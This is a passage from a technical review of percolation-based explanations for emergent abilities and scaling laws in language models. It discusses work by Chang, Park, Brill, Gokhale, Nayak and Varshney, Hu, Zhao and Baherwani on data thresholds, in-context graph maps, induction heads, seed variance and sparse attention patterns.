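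They also proved how the data requirement grows with the number of tokens n. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, full generalisation needs

N ≳ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

The exponent comes from a rough argument. Suppose each of the n³ possible questions is in the training data with probability q. About n input pairs lead to each intermediate result, and two such pairs share nq² third inputs on average. If that number is small, the chance that they share at least k is roughly (nq²)^k. A random graph of n nodes becomes connected when the chance of a link is about 1/n, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Setting these two probabilities equal gives q = n^(−1/2 − 1/(2k)), and multiplying by n³ gives the formula.

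| Shared third inputs per link | Exponent | Extra data if the tokens double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.0 times |
| 2 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| 3 | 2.33 | 5.0 times |
| Very many | 2.5 | 5.7 times |

For 50 tokens and k = 2, the formula gives 50^2.25, or about 6,600 examples, but it omits constants, so it is mainly useful for predicting growth. Scaling up from the 20,000 examples observed for 50 tokens, it predicts about 95,000 for 100 tokens. The measured exponent was 2.26, which matches the prediction for two shared inputs. The exponent stayed the same when the model grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and Mamba, an architecture without attention, also gave an exponent within the predicted range. These results are the best evidence so far that a threshold of this kind depends on the data, since the formal-language experiment used only one model size.

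Chang and colleagues prove their result using random intersection graphs, which link two nodes when they share enough features, and do not describe it as percolation. But for k = 1, the graph is the same as the one from the formal language, with pairs as entities, third inputs as properties and intermediate results as concept classes. Each of the n classes needs about √(n·n) = n links for a giant component, or n² in total, which matches the formula. The theorem requires every class to be fully connected, a stricter condition that adds only a logarithmic factor.

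In the 50-token language, the model again succeeded later than predicted. Each intermediate result has about 35 eligible pairs and 35 eligible third inputs, so giant components should form at about 50 × 35 = 1,750 examples, but the model needed about 20,000, or 11 times as many. By a similar rough calculation, requiring two shared inputs for each link would connect the classes by about 7,500 examples, and requiring about six would delay this to 20,000. Six shared inputs imply an exponent of 2.42, noticeably above the measured 2.26. Part of the gap may be due to the training budget, since the model was tested only 100 passes after it had fitted its training data.

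Chang and colleagues found that pairs with the same intermediate result had moved close together in the model's internal representations, more tightly where the evidence was stronger. The formal-language experiment gave only indirect evidence of this. By intervening on these representations, they confirmed that the model used them. A network can therefore use a chain of links without following it step by step.

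The paper also includes a task in which the graph can't form a large cluster. If x₂ affects the answer directly as well as through f₁, two pairs are interchangeable only if they also have the same x₂. In a language of 50 tokens, about half of the eligible pairs then have no partner, however much data the model gets. The models failed to generalise fully, even with 50,000 of the 61,000 eligible questions in the training data. After 36,000 passes, one model reached 96%, but without a common representation for each intermediate result. A network can therefore do well without a large cluster if it trains for long enough on most of the eligible questions.

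Training the model to write out the intermediate result before the answer reduces the data requirement. For a three-step task, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports a related pattern in models that compose several functions. Models that answered directly were 70–100% accurate in some settings and near 0% in others, depending on whether the test contained compositions equivalent to ones in the training data.

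### Graphs described in a prompt

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, looked for a transition in an already trained model. They placed familiar words at random on a hidden grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the list of words visited by a random walk on it. The model's parameters stayed fixed, so it could learn the grid only from the prompt. They measured the total probability the model gave to the current word's neighbors on the grid, and varied the prompt length and the grid size.

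The score rises slowly with prompt length at first, then the curve bends and climbs much faster. For square grids of 25 to 144 words, the prompt length at the bend grows as a power of the number of words in the grid. Hexagonal grids and rings show similar bends.

The model's internal representations also change. Park and colleagues averaged each word's representation over its recent appearances and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. The words showed no pattern related to the grid when the prompt was short, but formed a recognisable map of it when the prompt was long. The Dirichlet energy, which sums the squared distances between the representations of words that are neighbours on the grid, reached its minimum shortly before the score began to climb quickly.

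Park and colleagues propose percolation as a possible explanation. They prove that the lowest-energy representations form a map of the graph if they do not all collapse to one point. If the graph is in pieces, the main directions only separate the pieces from one another. The map might therefore appear when the links in the prompt join into one large cluster. They call the analogy "still loose" because their graphs are small and differ in size by a factor of only about six, while a proper test would need a factor of at least 100.

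A bigger problem with the analogy is that a random walk doesn't add links independently. The percolation threshold on a large square lattice, which is half of the links or about one link per node, applies only if links appear at random. Each step of a walk starts where the previous one ended, so the links in the prompt form a single cluster from the beginning, and no small clusters ever join. For rings, Park and colleagues did use random pairs of neighbours, but a long ring has no giant component until almost every link is present, because a few gaps cut it into short arcs. Percolation would therefore predict quite different curves for rings and grids. The analogy could still hold if the model took in only some of the links in its prompt, but nobody has shown that it does.

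The task also doesn't require connectivity. A path between an entity and a property suggests that they go together, but two words on a grid can be connected by a path without being neighbours.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit is a known mechanism that copies from earlier in the prompt. If *bird* once followed *apple*, the circuit predicts *bird* the next time *apple* appears. It consists of previous-token heads, which pass information from each word to the next, and induction heads, which use this information to find what followed the current word earlier. In a random walk, each word is followed by one of its neighbours, so copying always gives a valid answer.

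Arditi switched off different attention heads and measured the score on a 4 × 4 grid:

| Heads switched off | Score with a long prompt |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Without the induction heads, the map of the grid remained but the score collapsed, so the map alone is not enough to solve the task. Without the previous-token heads, the map disappeared too. Arditi suggests that the map is a by-product of mixing each word with the one before it. In a toy model, he gave 16 words random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. Doing this once was enough to produce the grid.

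Park and colleagues had considered and rejected copying because the model's curve did not match a formula for a learner that scores 1 as soon as a word has appeared once, or twice. On hexagonal grids, the model generally scored below that formula. This rules out perfect copying, but an imperfect copier would also score below it. Arditi acknowledges that his account also doesn't explain why the map becomes clear only late in the prompt, even though previous-token heads work from the start.

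Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model does both. They mixed walks on a grid and on a ring in one prompt and found maps of both graphs at once, in separate directions of the representation. They also copied internal activations from a run on one graph into a run on the other. The model's predictions then followed the graph the activations came from, even for links that had never appeared in the receiving prompt.

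That last result is weaker than it sounds because the activations came from a run whose long prompt very probably contained those links, so they could reflect neighbours that the model had already copied. The normalised Dirichlet energy, which should fall as the map forms, also rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828. The two separate maps are harder to explain by copying alone.

Even if the model builds a map, it may not be able to do much with it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could use such maps after the walk had ended and found that they did so poorly. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) explains the maps without percolation, by a general bias in these models towards representations that vary smoothly across the graph. Copying seems the best explanation for most of the score, so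 this experiment is weak evidence for percolation despite its sharp bends and power law.

### Natural text and open models

No published study appears to have measured the graph of facts in natural text or tracked such a graph across an open model's training checkpoints. Chang and colleagues leave natural data to future work.

In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) built graphs from the vocabularies of six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. Each token is a node, and two tokens are linked if their input embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them in the model) are similar enough. The similarity threshold serves as a control parameter, since lowering it adds links.

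These graphs don't show a sharp transition. At a mean degree of 1, where a simple random graph has its threshold, the largest cluster contains 0.6–5% of the vocabulary. It grows to half of the vocabulary only at a mean degree of about 6 to 11, compared with 1.4 in a random graph. The trained embeddings are far more fragmented than random ones with the same overall statistics.

This doesn't count against the percolation account. The links represent similarity between tokens at the end of training, which Hu points out is different from percolation during training. Many of the links are also trivial, since 26–42% join tokens that differ only in capital letters or spaces, and nearly all of the best-connected tokens are punctuation. In one test, Hu shifted a model's embeddings slightly, in a way that deleted 92% of the links. On two prompts, the text it wrote was indistinguishable, on the measures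 used, from the text after a random shift that deleted 9%, so the model evidently doesn't depend on this graph.

### Shared descriptors in the formal language

The rule in the coverage experiment suggests another reason why the ability appears so late in the formal language. Perhaps the model treats two entities as alike only after they have appeared with at least k of the same descriptors. The argument behind the coverage formula then gives, for a fixed number of classes,

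links needed ∝ |E|^(1 − 1/(2k)) · |K|^(1/2)

The exponent for properties is 1/2 for any k. This is an advantage over requiring repeated examples of each pair, which delays the transition but moves the exponent towards 1.

The rule still doesn't fit completely. With the published settings and k = 10, the threshold moves from iteration 126 to about 3,000. By then repeated pairs are common, which lowers the apparent exponent to about 0.4. With k = 20, the threshold comes at about 5,700 and the exponent is about 0.3. The observed threshold is 10,000 and the observed exponent is 0.5. The existing runs could test the rule's prediction that, for k = 10, doubling the number of entities should delay the ability by a factor of about 1.9. Ordinary percolation predicts a factor of 1.4.

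The matrix experiment suggests that the late rise in the formal language may also mark the point where the network learned to use data that were already connected. If so, the delay with more properties would have to be explained by how fast the network learns rather than by when the graph joins up.

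## Other percolation models, from clusters in data to graphs of skills

In the formal-language account, entities and properties are the nodes and training adds the links. Other researchers have applied percolation to graphs of possible inputs, algorithms, skills or reasoning steps. The choice of graph matters because a threshold can explain why an ability appears suddenly only if some property of the graph crosses that threshold as data, model size or computation grows.

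### Data as clusters on a lattice

The most detailed of these models, from Brill's (2024) *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, aims to explain why loss falls so smoothly with scale, and nothing in it crosses the percolation threshold. Its nodes are all the inputs a network could receive. If d numbers describe an input and each can take L values, the possible inputs form a d-dimensional grid, or hypercubic lattice, of L^d sites. Most of these inputs make no sense, just as most arrangements of pixels are noise. An occupied site represents a genuine input, and Brill assumes that every site has the same probability p of being occupied.

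Neighbouring occupied sites are linked, and a link means that the same function gives the right output for both inputs. A cluster is therefore a set of inputs that one function can handle. Brill's examples of separate behaviours are composing a sonnet, writing Python code and playing chess.

Scattering the occupied sites at random is a strong simplification. Brill justifies it by assuming that the format of the input is unrelated to the structure of the world it describes. He excludes tasks such as modular arithmetic, where the symbols follow the rules the network has to learn.

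### The threshold and the shape of clusters

*Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2024) reviews the standard derivations. In a space with many dimensions, a random path almost never returns to a site it has visited, so clusters contain practically no loops. A Bethe lattice, an infinite tree in which every site has z neighbours, is then a good approximation. A site in a d-dimensional grid has two neighbours along each axis, so z = 2d.

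An occupied site has z neighbours, and each of those leads to z − 1 new ones. The expected number of sites in the same cluster at distance l is therefore

g(l) = z(z − 1)^(l−1) · p^l

Every further step multiplies this number by (z − 1)p. As in the simple random graph, the threshold is the point where this factor equals 1:

p_c = 1/(z − 1)

With 100 dimensions, z is 200, and the threshold is 1/199, or about 0.5% of the sites.

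The sizes of the clusters follow from two calculations. Adding up g(l) over all distances shows that the average cluster around an occupied site grows as 1/(p_c − p) when p approaches the threshold from below. The other calculation concerns the number of clusters of size s. On a Bethe lattice, a cluster of s sites always has (z − 2)s + 2 empty neighbours, so the probability of any particular cluster is

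p^s · (1 − p)^((z−2)s+2)

Apart from the 2 in the exponent, this is p(1 − p)^(z−2) raised to the power s. The base is greatest at p_c, and near p_c the drop from its maximum is proportional to the square of the distance from p_c. Clusters therefore become exponentially rare beyond a size s₀ that grows as 1/(p_c − p)². With many dimensions, s₀ is about 200 sites when p is 10% below the threshold and about 20,000 when it is 1% below.

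Suppose the number of clusters of size s at the threshold falls as a power law, s^(−τ). The chance that a random occupied site belongs to a cluster of size s is proportional to s times the number of such clusters, and averaging the size adds another factor of s. The average then grows as s₀^(3−τ), or (p_c − p)^(−2(3−τ)). For this to match 1/(p_c − p), 2(3 − τ) must equal 1, so τ = 5/2 and clusters of twice the size are about 5.7 times as rare.

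Paths across the largest typical clusters have a length of order 1/(p_c − p). In a high-dimensional grid, such a path wanders like a random walk, so the distance between its ends is only about the square root of its length. The cluster's width therefore grows as (p_c − p)^(−1/2). Its size grows as (p_c − p)^(−2), which is the fourth power of the width, so its fractal dimension is 4. Doubling a cluster's width multiplies its number of sites by 16, even in a 100-dimensional grid. Both exponents, 5/2 and 4, hold for grids with more than six dimensions.

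### From cluster sizes to smooth loss

At or slightly below the threshold, the data consist of separate clusters of very different sizes. Learning a cluster's function lowers the total loss roughly in proportion to the cluster's size, so an efficient learner would start with the largest. Brill calculates that the k-th largest cluster has a size proportional to 1/k². The loss that remains after the first k clusters is then the sum of all later terms:

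1/(k+1)² + 1/(k+2)² + … ≈ 1/k

If each cluster takes one unit of the network's capacity, a network with N units has a loss proportional to 1/N. With limited data, a cluster whose share of the data is about 1/k² will probably appear among M examples if k is below √M, so the loss falls as 1/√M. Each cluster lowers the loss in a separate step, but the curves look smooth because the later steps are small. After the network has learned ten clusters, 5.8% of the loss remains. After 100, 0.6% remains, and each new cluster removes only about a hundredth of that.

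Brill identifies the clusters with the "quanta" of an earlier theory by Michaud and colleagues, in which networks learn discrete skills in order of usefulness. That theory assumed that the usefulness of skills follows a power law, and Brill tries to explain why using percolation.

However, the step from size to rank appears to be mistaken. A cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least as large as it is, which falls as s^(−3/2) when the exponent is 5/2. Brill instead uses the share of data points in those clusters, which falls as s^(−1/2) and leads to the 1/k² law. Counting clusters makes the size of the k-th largest proportional to k^(−2/3), a much flatter law. The largest cluster holds 61% of the data under the 1/k² law, but about 0.3% in a set of a million clusters that follow the flatter law.

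With the flatter law, the largest tenth of the clusters would contain about 46% of the data, and learning the clusters in order would still lower the loss smoothly, but not as 1/N. The percolation model therefore better explains why many small steps can add up to a smooth curve than why the curve has a particular exponent.

Above the threshold, one infinite cluster contains most of the data, and the network has to approximate a single function in ever finer detail. If it divides a region of dimension m into N cells, each cell has a width of about N^(−1/m). If the network predicts one constant value per cell, its error is proportional to the width, so its squared error falls as N^(−2/m). If it instead fits a linear function in each cell, as ReLU networks do, the squared error falls as N^(−4/m).

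Sharma and Kaplan had earlier proposed this kind of scaling for data on a smooth surface, or manifold. At the threshold, the infinite cluster has dimension 4, so with ReLU units, increasing the capacity tenfold reduces the squared error by the same factor. Far above the threshold, the cluster fills the whole space, and in 100 dimensions the same increase reduces the error by only 9%. Below the threshold, the same law describes how well a network learns each separate cluster, and it limits the total loss if the functions are hard to approximate.

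### Toy data and real language models

Brill tested the scaling laws on simulated data, using nearest-neighbour regression instead of a neural network. This method predicts a point's value from the closest training point. Brill gave the program each point's cluster and let it measure distances along the cluster's links. Each dataset had 316 clusters on a Bethe lattice with z = 200, and each cluster had between 300 and about 30 million sites. A random walk along the links set the target values.

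The error on a single cluster stayed at the level of guessing until the program had between one and about 20 training points from it, and then fell as a power law. Brill fitted this delay separately for each cluster and adjusted the number of training points accordingly. The total loss over 50 random seeds then followed the predicted curves closely. He also tried 2,000 ways of dividing 500 units of capacity among the clusters, and the best were consistent with the theoretical optimum.

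The match shows that the loss formula works for cluster sizes proportional to 1/k², but the experiment does not test the doubtful step, which is whether a lattice at its threshold produces such sizes. The program grew every cluster from a starting site, which favours large clusters in the same way as picking a random data point. Brill chose 316 clusters so that one, on average, would exceed the maximum size. If the number of clusters fell with size with an exponent of 5/2, that would take about 32 million clusters.

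Evidence from real language models has not settled the question either. Brill compares his predictions with the Chinchilla family of models, whose loss falls with exponents of about 0.35 for parameters and 0.28 to 0.37 for data, depending on the analysis. His theory predicts 0.5 for data. For parameters, it predicts 1 if capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, or 0.39 if it is proportional to the width of the network. Since he treats these values as the best possible scaling, the lower measured exponents do not refute his theory.

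### A critical point that training never crosses

The probability p describes the dataset as a whole. More training examples reveal more of the occupied sites, and a larger network models them in more detail, but neither changes p. Brill contrasts this fixed data distribution with the approach of Lubana and colleagues, who use percolation to model how a network learns.

Brill suggests that useful datasets lie near the threshold because people select learnable tasks. Far below it, almost every input would need its own rule, and far above it, the single function would depend on too many variables. The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured p for natural data.

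The model therefore explains smooth scaling and mostly predicts that abilities improve gradually too, because a network learns many clusters in parallel and each one by degrees. Brill allows for an abrupt gain at the smallest model size that learns a particular cluster, but expects that the gain may be too small to notice. He leaves open how networks scale on tasks that break his assumption about the input format, as three-digit addition seems to do.

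Brill also uses the model to predict what a network represents internally. The network should have context features, which identify an input's cluster and smaller groups within it, and component features, which locate the input inside its group. Near the threshold, component features should come in sets of four because the fractal dimension is four.

Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, built an artificial dataset to study such representations. They set p exactly to the threshold. To create a hierarchy inside each cluster, they start with isolated points and activate the links in random order. Whenever a link merges two groups, they give the merged group a hidden variable with a random value. A point's target is the sum of the hidden variables of all the groups it has belonged to, divided by the square root of the number of those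 groups. This resembles the growth of clusters in the formal language, but all the merging happens before training starts.

The number of clusters in this dataset does follow the exponent of 5/2. One version has a single cluster of 200,000 points in 100 dimensions. Brill and Carlson made the other by starting with 2 million points and removing all clusters with fewer than 500. By their formula, only about 6% of the points should remain, because most of the data at the threshold lies in small clusters.

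A small network with three main blocks, trained on each version, explained 94% of the variance in the targets for the single cluster and 88% for the many clusters, about as much as nearest-neighbour regression. A linear formula applied directly to the inputs explained 51% and 39%.

Brill and Carlson then fitted linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a hidden variable from the network's internal activity. The probes recovered the variables more accurately from the network than from the raw inputs, and the advantage was greatest for variables that covered small groups of points. Accuracy barely changed from one block to the next, so the network does not seem to assemble the hierarchy layer by layer. The probes show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The experiment examined only trained networks, so it cannot show whether the representations appeared suddenly.

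### Algorithms as nodes

Gokhale (2023), in *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks*, uses a graph in which a threshold can produce sudden abilities. Each node is an algorithm that the network might carry out, such as memorising the training examples or performing the actual calculation, and training moves the network from node to node. Training examples supply the links that make these moves possible, and Gokhale assumes that the mean degree is proportional to dataset size.

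If the dataset is smaller than some critical size D_c, no path leads from the memorising algorithm to the general one, however long training lasts. Above D_c, Gokhale assumes that the speed of the change is proportional to the excess data, so the time needed is

t ∝ 1/(D − D_c)

where D is the size of the dataset. A dataset 10% above the critical size should therefore need ten times as long as one that is twice the critical size. Gokhale reports that this agrees with earlier experiments on grokking, where generalisation comes long after memorisation. The paper contains no new experiments.

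The same graph could explain why some abilities appear only in larger models. A network with more parameters can express more algorithms, so increasing its size adds nodes to the graph. If every path to a good algorithm runs through a node that small networks cannot express, extra data will not help them reach it. Making the network large enough to add the missing node opens the path, as in percolation where nodes rather than links appear at random.

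Nobody can list the algorithms or count the links between them, so the theory cannot predict D_c or the critical model size. It also treats two different conditions as one, since a giant component can form while two particular nodes still lie outside it, and connecting the whole graph takes far more links. The path from memorising to generalising could open anywhere between these two points, or earlier if the links are not random.

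Gokhale uses percolation to explain sudden changes, but he derives smooth power laws for the loss from the distribution of barriers between algorithms. For this derivation, he assumes that the graph is already connected and that the network has to cross these barriers, most of which are low and a few very high.

### Skills as nodes

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) applies percolation to skills. It links two skills of the same level if enough different pairs of concepts connect them in the training texts and the model already has the simpler skills they require. As the computing budget grows, the model and its dataset grow together, and more pairs of skills become linked.

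Nayak and Varshney assume that a model can combine any two skills connected by a path, even if no text combined them directly. This is the same assumption as the one about *lawyer* and *stoic*, applied to skills instead of words. They also treat the links between skills as independent, so the skills form a simple random graph. With S skills, the graph's percolation threshold is a link probability of 1/S.

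A task that needs several skills succeeds if they are all in the giant component. If the component holds a share γ of the skills, the accuracy on a task with m skills is at least γ^m. The formula for the giant component then gives these values:

| Mean degree | Skills in giant component | Accuracy with 2 skills | Accuracy with 7 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 3% | 0.0005% |
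| 1.5 | 58% | 34% | 2% |
| 2 | 80% | 63% | 20% |
| 3 | 94% | 88% | 65% |

A task with seven skills reaches 50% accuracy only at a mean degree of 2.6, well above the value at which the giant component forms. Anyone who saw only the test scores would place the transition much too late. Raising almost any smoothly growing fraction to the seventh power also gives a late and steep rise, so the shape of the accuracy curve alone is not evidence of percolation.

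In their numerical example, Nayak and Varshney use 100 levels with 1,000 skills each, and links at higher levels require more evidence. A task that draws on a single level improves in one step, while a task that mixes neighbouring levels improves smoothly. If a task's levels fall into separate groups, accuracy rises, plateaus and rises again. Nayak and Varshney conclude that a plateau may precede another sudden improvement.

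That prediction is hard to test, because a plateau could just as well be permanent. The theory could also fit many different curves, depending on how the levels are chosen, and the paper does not measure the skills behind any real benchmark. Its contribution is to show that the same kind of threshold can produce a jump, a gradual rise or a staircase, depending on the mix of skills a test requires.

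### Reasoning steps as nodes

*How LLMs Learn to Reason* (Hu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a later stage of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A language model writes out solutions to problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful solutions more likely. The nodes of the paper's graph are coherent passages of reasoning. According to *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* (2025), which describes the underlying model, each passage ends where the language model has a real choice about how to continue. The links are the possible continuations, weighted by their probabilities, and a complete solution is a path.

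Hu and colleagues could not extract this graph from a language model, so they simulated the process in a small network called CoNet. After 20 training steps, CoNet had found a few short solution paths. After 50 steps there were many separate "skill islands", and by step 800 these had merged into one large component.

They connect this with the length of correct answers, which first falls and then rises. While the islands form, training finds shorter solutions to individual problems. Once the islands merge, solutions have to follow long routes because the web has few shortcuts. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters showed the same fall and rise in length, and a similar rise in reward, fast at first and then slow. The resemblance is suggestive, but answers could become longer for reasons unrelated to connectivity.

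The central hypothesis is that the mean degree of the web stays close to 2. This may be weaker evidence about learning than it seems, because any connected graph of n nodes without loops has n − 1 links, and so a mean degree just under 2. The giant component of a random graph also has a mean degree of about 2 just above the threshold, although the mean over the whole graph is about 1.

The result may even follow from how Hu and colleagues measured the web, because they counted only links with a probability above 0.95. If the probabilities of all continuations from a passage add up to 1, at most one can exceed 0.95. A graph with at most one outgoing link per node has a mean degree of at most 2, and if the graph is large and connected, its mean degree must be close to 2.

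The experiments on forgetting provide more independent evidence. Hu and colleagues interrupted the reinforcement learning with brief training on worked examples. Performance collapsed in both CoNet and the language model, then recovered quickly when reinforcement learning resumed. In CoNet, the interruption had cut a few links that held large parts of the web together, and later training repaired them. The same may have happened in the language model, but its collapse and recovery alone are not enough to confirm it.

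They also turned the interruption into a training method, applying it when the islands compete most strongly for links. With this method, the language model did better on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of problems than with ordinary reinforcement learning. This makes the theory useful for designing experiments, though the improvement could have another cause.

The merging of islands resembles percolation, but reinforcement learning strengthens links that lead to correct answers and weakens competing links, rather than adding links at random. The formula for the threshold of a random graph therefore does not directly apply.

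### Where the predictions conflict

| Model | Nodes | Links | What changes | Main prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lubana and colleagues | Entities and properties | Pairs in the training data | Amount of data | Sudden ability, delayed by the square root of the number of properties | Small Transformers |
| Brill | Possible inputs | Neighbours that share a function | Data and model size, but not the graph | Smooth loss | Simulated data |
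| Gokhale | Algorithms | Possible moves between algorithms | Data adds links, model size adds nodes | Critical dataset size and critical model size | Earlier grokking experiments |
| Nayak and Varshney | Skills | Combinations supported by training texts | Computing budget | Jumps, gradual rises or plateaus | Numerical examples |
| Hu and colleagues | Reasoning steps | Likely continuations | Reinforcement learning steps | Merging islands and longer answers | CoNet and one language model |

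The two models disagree most clearly about how performance within a single group of related inputs changes as data accumulate. Brill predicts that the error starts to fall after a handful of examples and then follows a power law. In the entity-property model, performance on unseen pairs should stay low until the links join up, and the number of links needed grows with the size of the group. Measuring the error on unseen members of groups of different sizes would distinguish the two models.

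The theories also conflict on the role of model size. Gokhale predicts that a network below a critical size will fail however much data it receives, while in the entity-property model the threshold depends only on the data. The coverage experiments of Chang and colleagues support the second view, since model size did not change how the data requirement grew. But even their smallest model may have been large enough for the task. Nayak and Varshney increase data and model size together, so their curves cannot show which of the two matters.

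The models also differ in what they predict after the transition. In a random graph, adding links beyond the threshold creates shortcuts, so paths become shorter and losing a single link matters less. Hu and colleagues predict that the web stays sparse as it grows, so paths become longer and a few links remain critical. Their forgetting experiment could test this in the formal language. Briefly training the model on a few misleading pairs should do little damage to its performance on other pairs if it had learned a dense graph of facts, but should sometimes make it fail on many pairs at once if it had learned a sparse web.

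## Repeated training runs and the search for attention patterns

If the links in the data determine when an ability appears, it should appear at almost the same time in every run. Models trained on the same stream of sentences share one graph, so their giant components form at the same iteration regardless of their initial parameters. Even separate streams from the same formal language would differ little. Chance might shift the point where one class connects by 10–20%, but the average over ten classes by only about 5%. By iteration 10,000, when the descriptive score begins to climb, the number of different pairs in the training data would vary between streams by about 0.1%.

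Repeated runs with different random seeds can therefore test the idea. A seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, such as a network's initial parameters and usually the order of its training data. If the timing varies widely between seeds, the likely cause is optimisation, the gradual adjustment of the parameters, because the connectivity of the data hardly varies.

### Scores with two peaks

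In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained the same kinds of model with different seeds and examined the full distribution of scores.

| Task | Seeds per setting | What the test required |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200 | Length 40, after training on lengths up to 35 |
| Counting | 250 | Length 60, after training on lengths up to 30 |
| Multiple choice | 80 in the main experiments | Questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge |
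| Turning statements into questions | 80 | Sentences where moving the first auxiliary verb is wrong |

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much. The multiple-choice experiment instead started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. Its last attention layer and output layer were reset to new random values, and the model was then trained further.

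At many model sizes the scores formed two peaks, one for failed runs and one for successful runs, with few runs in between. A jump in a scaling curve can therefore come from a small change in the share of runs that succeed. Suppose that failed runs score 0%, successful runs score 90%, and the share of successful runs rises from 45% to 55% between two model sizes. The mean score then rises from about 41% to 50%, while the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%. A researcher who trains one model of each size could see a jump, a flat line or even a drop, depending on chance. On the counting task, one seed gave a sudden jump and another an almost straight line, with the same data and settings.

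Averaging over seeds can therefore hide jumps that happen in every successful run. In the addition results, for example, the most common score jumps at a certain width or depth, while the mean and the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rise gradually. There is also a real threshold in model size, but it occurs at a smaller size than the jump. Successful runs first appear at three layers or two attention heads per layer, when most runs still fail.

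The two peaks remain visible when Zhao and colleagues replace accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't create them. The language models' ordinary training loss, however, has a single smooth peak.

More relevant data also raised the chance of success, as one would expect from a percolation account. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the further training, most of the 80 Qwen models scored near zero because they did not give valid answers. At 10% the models split into two groups, and the outcome still depended on the seed. Above 20%, all of them did about as well as guessing or better.

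These results show that adequate data does not guarantee an ability. On counting, for example, one-layer models were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on and always failed at longer ones. The tasks are a poor match for percolation, though. Counting past the training lengths doesn't require a chain of facts, and the question-forming examples were designed to fit two different rules, so no number of links between them could determine which rule is right. Zhao and colleagues also compared finished models, so their experiments provide little evidence about when an ability appears during a run.

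### When Pythia models learn to copy

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examines when capabilities emerge within a training run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues used the Pythia models, which are available in ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run has 154 checkpoints, or saved copies of the model.

In the main task, the prompt contains a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, which the model has to supply. All ten runs succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Successful runs of the same size learned to copy at widely different times, and larger models learned earlier on average.

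*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that in one run of a 410-million-parameter model, the probability of the right number stayed near zero for most of training and then rose steeply to about 0.6. The late checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, however, and a Pythia model trains on about 2 billion tokens between them, so the rise could be gradual within that interval. Different copying prompts also became solvable at different times within one run, so a benchmark that averaged over many prompts would show a gentler curve.

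To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that solved the task with the one just before it. For one attention head at a time, they recorded the later model's attention pattern on the prompt and imposed it on the same head in the earlier model, leaving everything else unchanged. They then imposed the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effect all at once, which recovered most of the gain. One of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token, and another to the token to be copied.

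The same method worked for repeating a word fragment, continuing a numbered list and choosing the right name in a sentence about two people. In each case, the earlier model could already use the relevant information once its heads attended to the right tokens. This is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck, but the transplant also supplies much of the solution. In a copying task, it provides most of the answer by identifying which token to copy.

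Percolation does not obviously explain the spread in timing. All the runs draw on the same collection of text, about 300 billion tokens, so the facts in their data should connect at nearly the same rate. But the spread does not necessarily come from the initial parameters either. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the additional runs, varied both the initial parameters and the way the text was cut into batches, so comparing these runs cannot separate the two influences.

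They also found training much more regular than the copying task suggests. Average benchmark scores and the main stages of learning were similar across seeds, apart from two unstable runs at the largest size. On individual questions, though, agreement between seeds was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means identical answers. Runs can evidently reach the same average with different sets of abilities, which would explain why results on a single prompt vary so much more across seeds than benchmark scores do.

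### Why some patterns are hard to find

Nobody knows the correct attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also built tasks where it is known. In one, the model receives 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on a fixed set of three input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The model has to discover which three positions matter for each output.

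The loss on each output stays flat for a long time and then suddenly drops. Models trained with different seeds learn the outputs in different orders and at different times. Around one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two attention heads went from attending almost evenly to all positions to attending to the right ones.

A lack of data cannot explain these plateaus. Each output involves 16 unknown yes-or-no choices, which could almost certainly be recovered from about 25 random examples with linear algebra. The network had trained on far more examples than that before the drop. When the researchers nudged the attention scores towards the correct positions, the plateaus disappeared. This happened even with eight relevant bits out of 16, a task on which an unaided model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps.

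Patterns of medium sparsity were the hardest to learn. With eight input bits, the models could learn every version of the task, but with 16 they struggled when about half of the bits mattered. With 32 they almost always failed within 10,000 steps, unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* compares learning to a search through possible patterns, which are most numerous when half of the positions matter. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16, and 12,870 ways to choose eight.

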